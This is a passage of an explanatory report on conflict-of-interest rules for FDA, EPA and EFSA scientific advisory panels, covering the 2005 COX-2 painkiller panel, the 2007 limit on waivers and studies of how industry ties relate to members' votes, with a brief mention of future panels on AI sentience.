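# Conflict-of-interest rules for scientific advisory panels at the FDA, EPA and EFSA, and their use for panels on AI sentience

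## What advisory panels do and how their members' interests are regulated

A scientific advisory panel is a group of outside experts who advise a government agency on scientific questions, such as whether a new drug works or how much of a pollutant people can safely breathe. Agencies use panels because their staff cannot cover every specialty and because the public may trust independent scientists more than officials. Conflict-of-interest rules limit who may sit on a panel and which topics each member may discuss.

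The rules exist because companies often pay the same experts an agency most wants to consult. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of a 1992 study of panels at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), traced the problem to drug and device makers having come to rely on academic researchers to develop and test their products. As a result, many of the people the FDA wanted to consult had ties to firms it regulated, some of them to many firms. A panel judging whether an AI system is sentient, meaning able to have experiences that matter morally, would probably face the same difficulty, since many of the people who know these systems best work for the companies that build them.

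Panel advice is seldom binding. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now the chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) of the U.S. Code, leaves decisions to the President or a federal officer unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The FDA can approve a drug even if its panel votes against it. In the European Union, the European Commission and the member states must take the scientific opinions of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) into account, but they may also weigh other factors. An agency that publicly overrules its own experts usually faces pressure to explain why, so companies care a good deal about who the experts are.

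### Panels at the FDA, the EPA and EFSA

The FDA has about 30 panels, which it calls advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Most members serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs a particular specialty. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have seats for 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative, and may also have a non-voting industry representative. Committees meet in public and often vote on a direct question, such as whether the FDA should approve a drug. Much of their work concerns a single product from a single company, known as the sponsor.

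Congress established the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Science Advisory Board in 1978 to advise the Administrator, who heads the agency and appoints the board's members. Many members are university scientists. The board reviews the research behind the agency's regulations and the agency's methods for estimating risk, while other EPA panels review particular chemicals or air pollutants. These reviews less often concern a single company's product, but a finding that a pollutant is more dangerous than previously thought can cost a whole industry money.

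EFSA has eleven permanent scientific panels, on subjects that include pesticides, genetically modified organisms and animal welfare. Under the European Union's Regulation 178/2002, the law that founded the agency, each panel has at most 21 members, whom EFSA's Management Board appoints for renewable five-year terms. The panels decide by majority, and EFSA publishes minority opinions. They have more responsibility than the FDA's committees in that they adopt the agency's own scientific opinions, whereas FDA staff review a drug and consult a committee during the review. Yet panel members are not EU officials and have no employment contract with the agency, according to an EFSA report on its independence policy. Most outside scientists on FDA committees do count as government employees for the purposes of criminal law.

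### Money, appearances and opinions

A panel member has a financial conflict of interest when they hold a stake, usually money, that could rise or fall with a matter they advise on. In January 2025 an FDA committee met to discuss an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. GAO reported that the FDA let the member take part on the grounds that the committee needed the member's expertise and that the two holdings made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate.

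An appearance issue is a relationship that breaks no financial rule but could lead a reasonable person to doubt a member's impartiality. The federal regulation on the subject, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), gives the example of a Defense Department employee who leads the testing of a new jet engine. The employee's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes the engine and is responsible for promoting it. No money passes between the two friends, and the regulation does not list friendship among the relationships that call for review, but the employee could reasonably conclude that others would question the arrangement.

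A prior position is a view on the question that a member has already stated in public. In 2007, for example, the EPA removed a toxicologist from a panel on flame retardants after an industry group objected to opinions she had expressed about one of the chemicals. The National Academies used the term "intellectual bias" for the worry that a scientist may be too sure of an answer, or too well known for it, to approach the question with an open mind or to appear to do so. They found this problem as perplexing as financial conflicts, but their study addressed it late and briefly.

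US ethics law gives little guidance on positions a panel member has already taken. The criminal statute covers only financial interests. Under a note in the appearance regulation, nothing in the regulation should keep people out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views, but the note does not mention scientific views. FDA rules do allow a committee member to be removed for demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice. But someone who has studied a question for twenty years has probably reached a conclusion about it, and an agency that removed everyone with a conclusion would lose much of the expertise it wanted.

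### The available tools

Every system begins with a declaration of interests, a form on which a member lists investments, jobs, grants and other ties. If the agency finds a problem on the form, it can order a recusal, which keeps the member out of one meeting or topic but not off the panel. It can also order an exclusion, which means declining to appoint the person or dismissing someone already serving. In the United States, an agency can instead issue a waiver, a written decision that lets a member take part despite a financial conflict, or an appearance authorization, which does the same when the issue is the appearance of a conflict.

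A cooling-off period is the time that must pass after a tie ends before a person may serve. Unlike the other tools, balance applies to the panel as a whole. The members together must represent a fair range of views, though individual members may hold strong ones. This makes balance the most natural tool for dealing with prior positions, but it does not prevent members with opposing views from all owning the same stock.

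US law relies mainly on recusal and waiver. The National Academies explained that this suits the FDA because, when the agency appoints a member, it generally does not know which products will come before the committee over the next few years, so it cannot tell which of the member's ties will matter. The law therefore lets the FDA appoint people with industry ties and restricts their participation one agenda item at a time.

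### The American rules

The Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates the panels themselves. It covers almost any committee, board or task force that a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, except groups made up entirely of federal employees and groups created by the National Academies. FDA officials told GAO that the Act also doesn't cover the agency's "expert panels", which are roundtable discussions. The FDA held five of them in 2025.

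Under the U.S. Code, an advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Safeguards must also prevent special interests and the official who appoints the members from improperly influencing the advice. The agency must announce meetings in advance and open them to the public, and interested people may submit statements. It keeps detailed minutes and makes the committee's papers available for inspection. An agency head may close part of a meeting, but only with written reasons.

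The openness rules are specific enough for an outsider to check compliance, but the requirement for balance is much harder to enforce. According to Walters's *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, courts have mostly either refused to review balance or deferred heavily to the agency, because judges said they could find no meaningful standard in the Act's text. In practice, the agency that picks a panel is also the main judge of whether it is balanced.

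Individual members are subject to a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It makes it a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interest can also belong to a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, a prospective employer or an organization where the person works or serves as a director. The FDA guidance document *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) describes some of these as imputed interests. A professor who has never taken a company's money can have a conflict because her university has a stake in the product under review.

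The statute sets no minimum amount. The National Academies found that by 1992 the FDA had come to read the law so broadly that it affected virtually every committee member, and the agency had to consider waivers at almost every meeting. In 1996, the Office of Government Ethics began issuing regulations that exempt some minor interests, including small holdings of publicly traded stock. The 2014 edition set one such limit at $15,000.

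Above those limits, a member needs a waiver, and section 208 provides two tests for granting one:

- Under subsection (b)(1), the official who appointed the employee must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work.
- Under subsection (b)(3), which Congress added in 1989 for advisory committee members alone, the official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

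The (b)(1) test depends on the size and character of the stake. Under the (b)(3) test, the agency weighs the stake against the committee's need for the member, so a member whose stake is too large for a (b)(1) waiver may still obtain one under (b)(3) if that need is great enough. The FDA's standard waiver form applies (b)(3) to outside experts and (b)(1) to regular government employees. In the January 2025 waiver, the agency cited both the member's expertise and the modest size of the holdings.

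The conflict remains under either kind of waiver. According to the National Academies, an agency that grants a waiver acknowledges the conflict and waives the member's criminal liability.

Section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers appearance issues. It lists "covered relationships", which include those with close relatives, business contacts, employers from the past year and organizations in which the person is active. Chairing an advocacy group therefore creates an appearance issue when the group is a party to the matter, but merely sharing its opinions or paying its dues does not.

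If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question a member's impartiality, the member may not take part unless the agency decides that the government's interest in the member's participation outweighs the concern. A reputation for honesty does not count in the member's favor. Recusal over a former employer lasts one year from the date of resignation and is the closest these federal rules come to a cooling-off period. FDA waivers become public, but appearance authorizations generally do not. FDA officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally prohibit releasing them.

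### Independent experts and industry representatives

These laws apply to members who serve as special government employees, outside experts who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year. The government wants these members' own judgment, whereas representative members speak for a group, such as drug manufacturers. The conflict rules exempt representatives, since it would make little sense to screen an industry representative for ties to industry.

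The distinction is less clear at the FDA, which can appoint an industry representative as a special government employee and rely on a specific exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) gives the example of a panel on eye devices. The non-voting industry representative may discuss a company's new lens implant even though she works for a competitor and owns stock in it. The consumer representative on the same panel would need a waiver to discuss the lens if he owned $30,000 of stock in the company that makes it.

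The difference makes sense as long as everyone involved knows whom each member speaks for. It also means that a scientist with industry ties would escape the conflict rules if an agency called her a representative, even if it then treated her advice as independent. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees, except those on which federal law requires them.

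### One company or a whole industry

The strictness of the American rules also depends on what the panel is discussing. The Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014) sorts government business into three tiers. The broadest is policy that affects large and varied groups of people, which section 208 does not cover. The middle tier, legally termed particular matters of general applicability, is matters that focus on an identifiable class, such as all the companies in an industry. The narrowest is matters that involve specific parties, such as one company's application to sell one drug.

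Section 208 covers both class matters and specific-party matters, but section 2640.203(g) of the ethics regulations removes much of the restriction on class matters for advisory committee members. The Department of Health and Human Services, in *Exception for Particular Matter of General Applicability*, calls this the most significant exception open to them. A special government employee on an advisory committee may take part in a class matter even if his or her outside employer, or prospective employer, has a stake in the result, as long as the matter has no "special or distinct effect" on the member or the employer beyond its effect on the class. The exception does not cover stock in the employer.

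The 2014 text of the Code of Federal Regulations gives three examples. A chemist at a large drug company may help write recommended standards for AIDS vaccine trials even though the company is developing an AIDS vaccine, because the standards would affect every developer. A university employee may not help evaluate that university's performance on a cancer research grant, because the evaluation concerns one party. An engineer who works for a defense contractor and owns $20,000 of its stock may not work on new missile concepts that would affect the company, unless he gets a waiver or another exemption applies.

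| Matter before the panel | Member's employer has a stake | Member owns stock in an affected company | Member has an appearance issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| A class, such as an industry | May take part if the employer is affected only as one of the class | Needs a waiver unless the holding is small | Usually no restriction |
| A specific company | Needs a waiver | Needs a waiver unless the holding is small | Needs an authorization |

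The exemption lets an industry employee advise on a rule for the whole industry without a waiver, and so without the public explanation that comes with one. The reasoning seems to be that a standard for everyone gives no company an edge over its rivals. That is true, but companies in the same industry also share interests, such as cheaper trials or looser limits on a pollutant, and an industry-wide rule can affect far more money than a decision about one product.

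The exemption is harder to use when the class is very small. A neighboring exemption, for government employees on leave from universities, has the same "distinct effect" condition. The regulation gives the example of a grant program that is open to all universities but that only two or three could realistically obtain. An employee on leave from one of those universities may not help design the program.

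### The European starting point

The EU rules start from a broader and much shorter text, Article 37 of Regulation 178/2002, which requires members of EFSA's scientific panels to act "independently of any external influence". Each year they sign a declaration of commitment and a declaration of interests, which must list any direct or indirect interests that "might be considered prejudicial to their independence". At every meeting, panel members and outside experts in the panels' working groups must also declare any such interests related to the agenda items. Article 38 requires EFSA to publish the declarations. An FDA committee member's disclosure form, by contrast, is confidential, and the public learns about a financial interest mainly when the agency grants a waiver for it.

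Article 37 covers more than financial interests, and its wording is broad enough to include a research affiliation or perhaps a public stance. But it does not define which interests are serious enough to keep someone off a panel, and it has no equivalent of the American waiver tests or criminal penalties. Article 28 makes the absence of conflicts a condition of appointment and refers to EFSA's independence policy for the details, so the agency has had to set most of the limits itself.

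The European Union also handles balance and representation differently. EFSA selects panel members for their scientific expertise and independence, and to give each panel the mix of disciplines it needs. It uses geographical spread to decide between equally qualified candidates. Range of viewpoints is not a criterion. Representatives of industry, farmers, consumers and environmental groups instead have voting seats on EFSA's Management Board, where they help appoint the scientists but do not write the scientific opinions.

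## The FDA's 2005 painkiller panel and the limit on waivers

In February 2005 the FDA asked a panel of 32 outside advisers whether three painkillers, Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex, were safe enough to sell. The panel backed Celebrex almost unanimously and the other two narrowly. A week later *The New York Times* reported that ten members had financial ties to companies that made or were developing such drugs. Without those ten, the two close votes would have gone the other way. Congress responded in 2007 by limiting how many waivers the FDA could grant, but repealed the limit in 2012.

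### The safety question

All three drugs are COX-2 inhibitors, which relieve pain by blocking an enzyme involved in inflammation. Merck meant Vioxx to cause fewer stomach and intestinal problems than older painkillers such as ibuprofen, and millions of people took it after its launch in 1999, according to Michigan Public (2018). Merck withdrew it in September 2004. In a trial lasting up to three years, patients taking Vioxx were about twice as likely to have a heart attack, stroke or other serious cardiovascular event as patients taking a placebo.

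The evidence on the other two drugs was patchier. After the meeting, two senior FDA officials reviewed it in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005). In one long trial, Celebrex raised the risk to 2.5 times that of a placebo at the lower dose and 3.4 times at the higher dose, but a nearly identical trial found almost no increase. Bextra had no long-term trials, but two short trials in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery found that it about doubled the risk.

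It was also unclear whether patients would be safer on older painkillers. Vioxx did worse than the older drug naproxen in a large trial, but several large trials comparing other COX-2 inhibitors with older drugs showed no clear difference. An adviser could therefore accept that all three drugs endangered the heart and still want doctors to be able to prescribe them.

The FDA put the question to a joint meeting of its arthritis and drug safety committees. The chair, Alastair Wood of Vanderbilt University, told members that the randomized trials showed a far larger safety signal than the FDA had seen for any drug withdrawn on safety grounds, The Hospitalist reported. A lot of money was also at stake, and Celebrex alone had sales of $3.3 billion the year before, according to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*.

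### The votes with and without the ten members

At the newspaper's request, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that often criticized the FDA and the drug industry, searched medical journals and other public records for the panelists' ties. It found ten members who had consulted for or taken research money from Merck, Pfizer or Novartis. Merck made Vioxx, Pfizer made the other two drugs, and Novartis was seeking approval for a COX-2 inhibitor of its own. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* gives the votes, from which the split for each drug follows:

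| Drug | All 32 members | The ten with reported ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex: stay on the market? | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra: stay on the market? | 17–13, two abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstentions |
| Vioxx: return to the market? | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

The last column is each side's total minus the ten members' votes. For Bextra, that leaves 8 votes in favor (17 − 9) and 12 against (13 − 1). For Vioxx, it leaves 8 in favor (17 − 9) and 14 against (15 − 1). Both drugs lose their majorities, while Celebrex easily keeps its majority. Across the three drugs, the ten members cast 28 of their 30 votes in favor, or 93 percent. The other members cast 37 of a possible 66 votes in favor, or 56 percent.

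A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. If ties had nothing to do with votes, ten members picked at random from the 32 would include nine or more supporters of Vioxx only about 6 times in 1,000. The result still calls for some caution, because a newspaper is more likely to write about a panel with such a gap than about one without.

The recalculation also leaves ten seats empty, which the FDA would presumably have filled. Vioxx would then have kept its majority only if at least nine of the ten replacements had supported it, and Bextra only if at least eight had. Each drug had the support of fewer than half of the other 22 members, so replacements with similar views would very probably have reversed both results.

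None of this proves that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may hire researchers who already think well of a type of drug. A painkiller company may, for example, hire an arthritis specialist who has seen many patients whom the older drugs failed to help. Such people might have voted the same way without the money. But the votes were close enough that two switched votes would have defeated Vioxx, and three would have defeated Bextra. Statistical studies of many FDA panels have since produced mixed results on whether financial ties predict votes.

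The choice of which ties to count also matters. CSPI found links to drug makers among 17 more panelists, according to NZ Herald's *Vioxx 'conflicts' queried*. Three of those links were to Merck or Pfizer, but the analysis left them out as too old to be relevant. A recalculation that removed everyone with a reported link to the industry would have left only five of the 32 members.

Eight of the ten members said their ties had not influenced their votes, and the other two declined to comment. Some said most or all of their research money had gone to their universities. John Farrar, a University of Pennsylvania neurologist with research funding from Pfizer, thought the FDA would struggle to find good people who had never spoken to a drug company. Curt Furberg, an epidemiologist on the panel who had no such ties, said he was uncomfortable with a "Pfizer-friendly undertone" at the meetings.

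### How the FDA handled the ties

Before the meetings, an FDA official read a statement on conflicts of interest. In it, the FDA described the agenda as "issues of broad applicability" and noted that the panel was not approving any products. The agency acknowledged that members might have conflicts but said the general nature of the discussion mitigated them.

The FDA had some basis for treating this as a class matter, since the meeting concerned a type of drug. But the panel voted separately on three named products from two companies, and members almost certainly knew which company each vote would help.

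The FDA did not tell the public which members had which ties. Wood thought it should have, calling himself "a great believer in letting it all hang out." The agency replied that it had screened the members under the same ethics guidelines it used for every committee.

CSPI also said that the ten members' presence appeared to violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It had a better case against the FDA's policy than for this legal claim, which looks doubtful because the ban on taking part despite a financial interest comes from section 208, not from that Act.

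The FDA overrode the panel on Bextra. In April 2005 Jenkins and Seligman recommended asking Pfizer to withdraw the drug, mainly because of a danger specific to Bextra, a higher rate of serious skin reactions. The agency had received reports of seven deaths, and no evidence showed that Bextra had any advantage over other painkillers that might offset the risk. The FDA announced that month that Pfizer had agreed to suspend sales.

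The two officials concluded that the data were not sufficient to rank the three drugs by heart risk, and that older painkillers probably shared the risk. They recommended a prominent warning on all prescription drugs of this kind, with extra detail for Celebrex, which stayed on the market. They also said that any proposal from Merck to bring back Vioxx should first go to another advisory committee. So the ten members' votes did not decide what happened to either Bextra or Vioxx, although a vote against Bextra would have made the FDA's decision easier to defend.

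### From the panel to the 2007 Act

Senator Charles Grassley, who was already reviewing the FDA's monitoring of drug safety, wrote to the agency that the votes were now "justly or unjustly, tainted", according to California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry*. Senator Edward Kennedy called for full disclosure of panel members' conflicts. In 2006 Representative Maurice Hinchey went further and proposed an outright ban on waivers for FDA advisers.

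The FDA objected that it would lose the experts it needed to make drug policy. Steven Galson, who ran its drug center, said that bills with "extreme views" of what counted as a conflict threatened the whole committee system (FDAnews, *Eliminating Conflict-of-Interest Waivers Will Threaten System, Says FDA*, 2006). He added that someone would always criticize the panels because FDA decisions were so important.

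Congress limited waivers instead of banning them, in Section 701 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which took effect that October. The codified text from the Government Publishing Office (GPO) begins with recruitment. It required the FDA to look for candidates at universities, professional societies and patient and consumer groups, paying attention to the committees with the most vacancies. The FDA also had to check candidates' finances before appointing them, so that it could choose people less likely to need waivers later.

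A member with a financial interest in the matter could take part only if the FDA found this necessary to give the committee "essential expertise". The agency then had to post the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, on its website at least 15 days before the meeting. If it learned of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it could post this information as late as the day of the meeting. The public would no longer depend on a newspaper to search medical journals for ties that needed a waiver. The FDA also had to report to Congress every year on vacancies and waivers.

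### How the limit worked

The limit on waivers is easy to misread. GAO describes it as a maximum share of meeting slots, set at 95 percent in fiscal 2008 and falling to 75 percent in fiscal 2012. Read literally, that would have let the FDA grant waivers to 95 of every 100 participants, which is hardly a limit. In the statute the percentages apply to the rate at which the FDA granted waivers in 2007. The calculation has four steps:

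1. For every committee meeting in fiscal 2007, count the members who took part, and add up the counts. The total is the number of meeting slots.
2. For the same meetings, count the members who received a waiver or another of the exceptions the Act lists, and add up those counts.
3. Divide the second total by the first to get the base percentage.
4. Multiply the base percentage by 95 percent for fiscal 2008, 90 percent for 2009, 85 percent for 2010, 80 percent for 2011 and 75 percent for 2012.

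Suppose, purely for illustration, that the FDA had filled 1,000 meeting slots in 2007 and granted 200 waivers. The base percentage would be 20 percent. If the number of slots stayed at 1,000 each year, the limits would be:

| Fiscal year | Share of the 2007 rate | Highest permitted waiver rate | Waivers allowed per 1,000 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 95% | 19% | 190 |
| 2009 | 90% | 18% | 180 |
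| 2010 | 85% | 17% | 170 |
| 2011 | 80% | 16% | 160 |
| 2012 | 75% | 15% | 150 |

The statute's wording is slightly off because it limits the *number* of exceptions to a *percentage*, which makes sense only as a limit on the rate. In the Congressional Research Service report *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*, Williams (2009) also read it as a yearly cut in the proportion of members with exceptions.

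The limit on waivers was fairly mild. After five years the FDA could still grant them at three quarters of the 2007 rate. It could also divide them among its centers as it liked, so one committee could have many members with waivers if others had few.

The limit was also crude because it counted a waiver for a few thousand dollars the same as one for $100,000, and a member who needed waivers for three meetings used up three. Interests exempt under the ethics regulations, such as an employer's stake in an industry-wide question, did not count. The FDA could therefore reduce its waiver rate by treating more meetings as general, which was how it had described the painkiller meeting.

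### Could the FDA have found advisers without conflicts?

The limit made sense only if the FDA could find other experts who were about as good. The agency had commissioned a study of that question from a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, which delivered it in October 2007, a month after the Act became law. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) examined 16 meetings from December 2005 to October 2006, choosing ones at which the committee voted on safety and effectiveness and at least one regular member had a waiver. Of the 124 regular members they studied, 32 had waivers.

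They scored each member on years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and H-index. A researcher has an H-index of 20 if 20 of his or her papers have at least 20 citations each. The authors converted each measure to a scale from 0, for the lowest member in the sample, to 1, for the highest:

scaled score = (member's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

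A member's expertise index was the average of the four scaled scores. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and those without averaged 0.31, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the other measures are equal, this gap is equivalent to about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications.

This supports the FDA's claim that industry and the agency wanted the same people. FDA staff and former committee members told GAO much the same in 2008. But the index measures a researcher's whole career and is weak evidence of whether someone understands the drug in question. Company funding may also raise a researcher's score, since running a company's trials is one way to publish more papers.

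The median waiver covered interests worth $14,500 and the largest covered $102,922, but the authors found no significant correlation between the dollar amount and expertise as measured by the index. This is evidence against a simple version of the FDA's argument, in which the agency has to accept large conflicts to get the best people. It suggests that the FDA might have been able to refuse waivers for the largest interests without losing its most accomplished advisers. A limit only on the number of waivers did nothing to encourage this.

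Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people who could have replaced 17 members with waivers at the four meetings where waivers were most common. They found 70 candidates, most with an expertise index at least as high as the average for members with waivers. But many of the 70 seemed likely to need waivers themselves, judging by the disclosures in their journal articles. Ackerley and colleagues called the prospect of panels without conflicts "speculative" and warned that the extra screening could delay important decisions.

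Six public-interest groups, including CSPI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that 30 of the 70 candidates had reported no conflicts, and that the consultants had found all 70 in only 88 employee-hours, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). That is almost two apparently unconflicted candidates per seat, with about three hours of searching for each.

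The groups were right that the search cost little, but the consultants had not asked any of the candidates whether they would serve. Journal disclosures also don't reliably show what stock a researcher owns. Some fields had fewer suitable candidates than the average suggests. For one member, an expert in health literacy, the search found only one scholar with a higher index. On this evidence, the FDA could probably have replaced many of its conflicted members, but not all, and not always in time for a meeting.

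### Vacancies and the 2012 repeal

The FDA did have trouble filling seats, and as many as 24 percent were vacant in fiscal 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, an article in a trade publication on drug regulation. That year Congress removed the limit on waivers in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which also renewed the fees that companies pay the FDA. Pink Sheet expected the repeal to make vacancies easier to fill. That is the most likely reason for the repeal, along with the FDA's old complaint about losing expertise. The schedule was ending anyway, since the 2007 Act set no figure for any year after fiscal 2012.

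It is unclear how much the limit contributed to the empty seats. It applied to existing members who needed a waiver for a particular meeting, but it could still discourage appointments, because an agency with few waivers has good reason to avoid candidates who will often need them. The 2007 Act also required the FDA to consider the likely need for waivers when screening candidates. But recruitment had other weaknesses. FDA officials told GAO in 2008 that their most effective method was word of mouth, which could produce only a limited number of nominations.

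Waivers did not rebound after the limit ended in 2012, so the limit was not the only thing holding them down. GAO puts the waiver rate between zero and almost 4 percent a year from fiscal 2015 through 2024, when no limit was in force. By comparison, waivers covered 23 percent of attendances at the 16 meetings in the consultants' study, but that figure overstates the usual rate because those meetings were chosen for having waivers.

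The FDA's own policy probably accounts for much of this. Williams noted in 2009 that the agency had in some respects gone further than the Act required. Its August 2008 guidance, which set out a ten-step procedure for deciding who could take part, stayed in effect for several years after the limit ended. The agency also still had to publish waivers after the repeal, and an official who has to explain a waiver in public may prefer to find someone else.

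The stricter approach seems to have reduced the panels' expertise. Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that the average expertise of FDA drug committee members dropped sharply after Congress in effect excluded people with financial conflicts. That fits the consultants' finding that members with waivers had stronger records, though a panel with fewer publications does not necessarily give worse advice.

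Pink Sheet has reported that the FDA's drug center had dealt with most of its vacancies, but also that senior officials continued to blame strict conflict rules for empty seats. The FDA still granted few waivers after the limit was repealed, so the repeal alone could not have done much to bring back experts who needed waivers.

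## Whether ties and disclosure change advice: studies of FDA votes and laboratory experiments

Excluding experts with industry ties can deprive a panel of expertise, so the case for excluding them depends largely on whether the ties affect their advice. Researchers have tested this by comparing the votes of FDA panel members with and without ties. Most studies found small differences or none. The largest effect was among members who sat on advisory boards for the company whose drug was under review but not for any of its competitors. Psychologists have also tested whether disclosing a conflict makes it harmless, and in the best-known experiment disclosure made it more harmful.

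### Ties to sponsors and ties to competitors

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined transcripts of 221 meetings that FDA drug committees held from 2001 through 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over how little it disclosed. An official read a statement on conflicts at the start of all but one of the meetings, and the researchers recorded what these statements disclosed. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting participant had a conflict.

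The researchers could analyze votes at only 76 meetings, where the panel answered a yes-or-no question about a particular product. The 2005 painkiller meeting fell outside the study period, and they would have left it out anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general discussion.

A simple count of votes would make members with ties look biased if they happened to attend more meetings about drugs with stronger evidence. Lurie and colleagues therefore compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, then combined the results across meetings into a relative risk. A relative risk of 1.10 means that members with ties were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than members without ties, for example 55 percent of the time instead of 50. This method cannot use unanimous votes or meetings where nobody had a tie, so the sample shrank again, to 23 meetings.

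The FDA disputed that interpretation and paid for a larger study by Eastern Research Group, the firm that had measured committee members' expertise in 2007. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) obtained Public Citizen's data, extended the period to early 2008, and added committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines. This brought the total to 172 meetings. The table shows the relative risks from both studies, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference between the two groups.

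| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Meetings | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 11 | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) | 39 |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 18 | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) | 57 |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 23 | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) | 71 |

Members with ties to the sponsor were, if anything, less likely to support its drug, though both intervals include 1. Members with ties to a competitor were more likely to support it, even though they would seem to have a financial interest in opposing it.

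Both teams checked this with a simulation. They assumed that each member with a tie was as likely to vote yes as the members without ties at that meeting, and reran the votes many times (100,000 in the 2006 study). In the larger sample, members with ties to competitors cast 95 favorable votes, while the simulation predicted about 83, and chance alone would usually have produced between 72 and 93. So the odd result still appeared in the larger sample on this test, although the relative risk was no longer statistically significant.

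The FDA concluded that members with ties tend to vote against the financial interests of the companies they work with, and took this as evidence that ties do not bias their votes. This assumes that approving a drug hurts the sponsor's rivals. Often it does, but a company with a similar drug in development may gain when a panel accepts a short trial or tolerates a side effect, because its own drug may then face the same lenient standard.

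Lurie and colleagues suggested other explanations. Working for any drug company may be a sign of a favorable attitude to the industry, and the FDA may have screened out the more serious ties to sponsors before the meetings. They also warned that 11 meetings were too few to say much about ties to sponsors. Their estimate was compatible with members being 61 percent less likely to 39 percent more likely to support a drug from a company they had ties to.

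They explained the 10 percent figure less carefully, describing it as a greater likelihood that the *meeting* would favor the drug. The calculation concerned individual votes, and a small change in one member's vote usually doesn't change the panel's majority.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug committee members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011. Earlier researchers had grouped everyone with a tie to the sponsor together. Pham-Kanter separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors.

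Her statistical model estimated an odds ratio for each group, which is the odds that its members voted for the sponsor divided by the odds for members with no ties. The odds are the chance of a favorable vote divided by the chance of an unfavorable one. The Upshot's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gave the voting rates for three of the rows below.

| Group of members | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
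|---|---|---|---|
| All members | – | – | 52% |
| Ties to the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 63% |
| On advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 84% |
| Ties to the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | about 56% |

The last percentage is an estimate from the odds ratio. A 52 percent chance corresponds to odds of 0.52 ÷ 0.48, or 1.08. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.16 gives odds of 1.26, which is a chance of 1.26 ÷ 2.26, or about 56 percent. This is approximate because 52 percent is the rate for all members, not just those without ties. The same calculation for members with ties only to the sponsor gives 62 percent, close to the published 63.

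The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* found that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it also tended to vote more favorably when they had no ties to competitors. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties. Pham-Kanter detected no bias among members with ties only to competitors, so her larger sample gives little support to the puzzling result in the two earlier studies.

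Several ties might plausibly matter less than one. A specialist who consults for five companies doesn't depend much on any of them, and helping one may annoy the other four. A member who advises a single company may also come to know its staff and feel loyal to its product. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that a simple tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad."

Her results do not firmly establish this distinction. The odds ratio for members with several ties was not significantly different from 1, but that does not show it was different from 1.49, the ratio for members tied only to the sponsor. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.75 for members with several ties and 1.04 to 2.1 for members tied only to the sponsor. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups could easily be due to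 chance.

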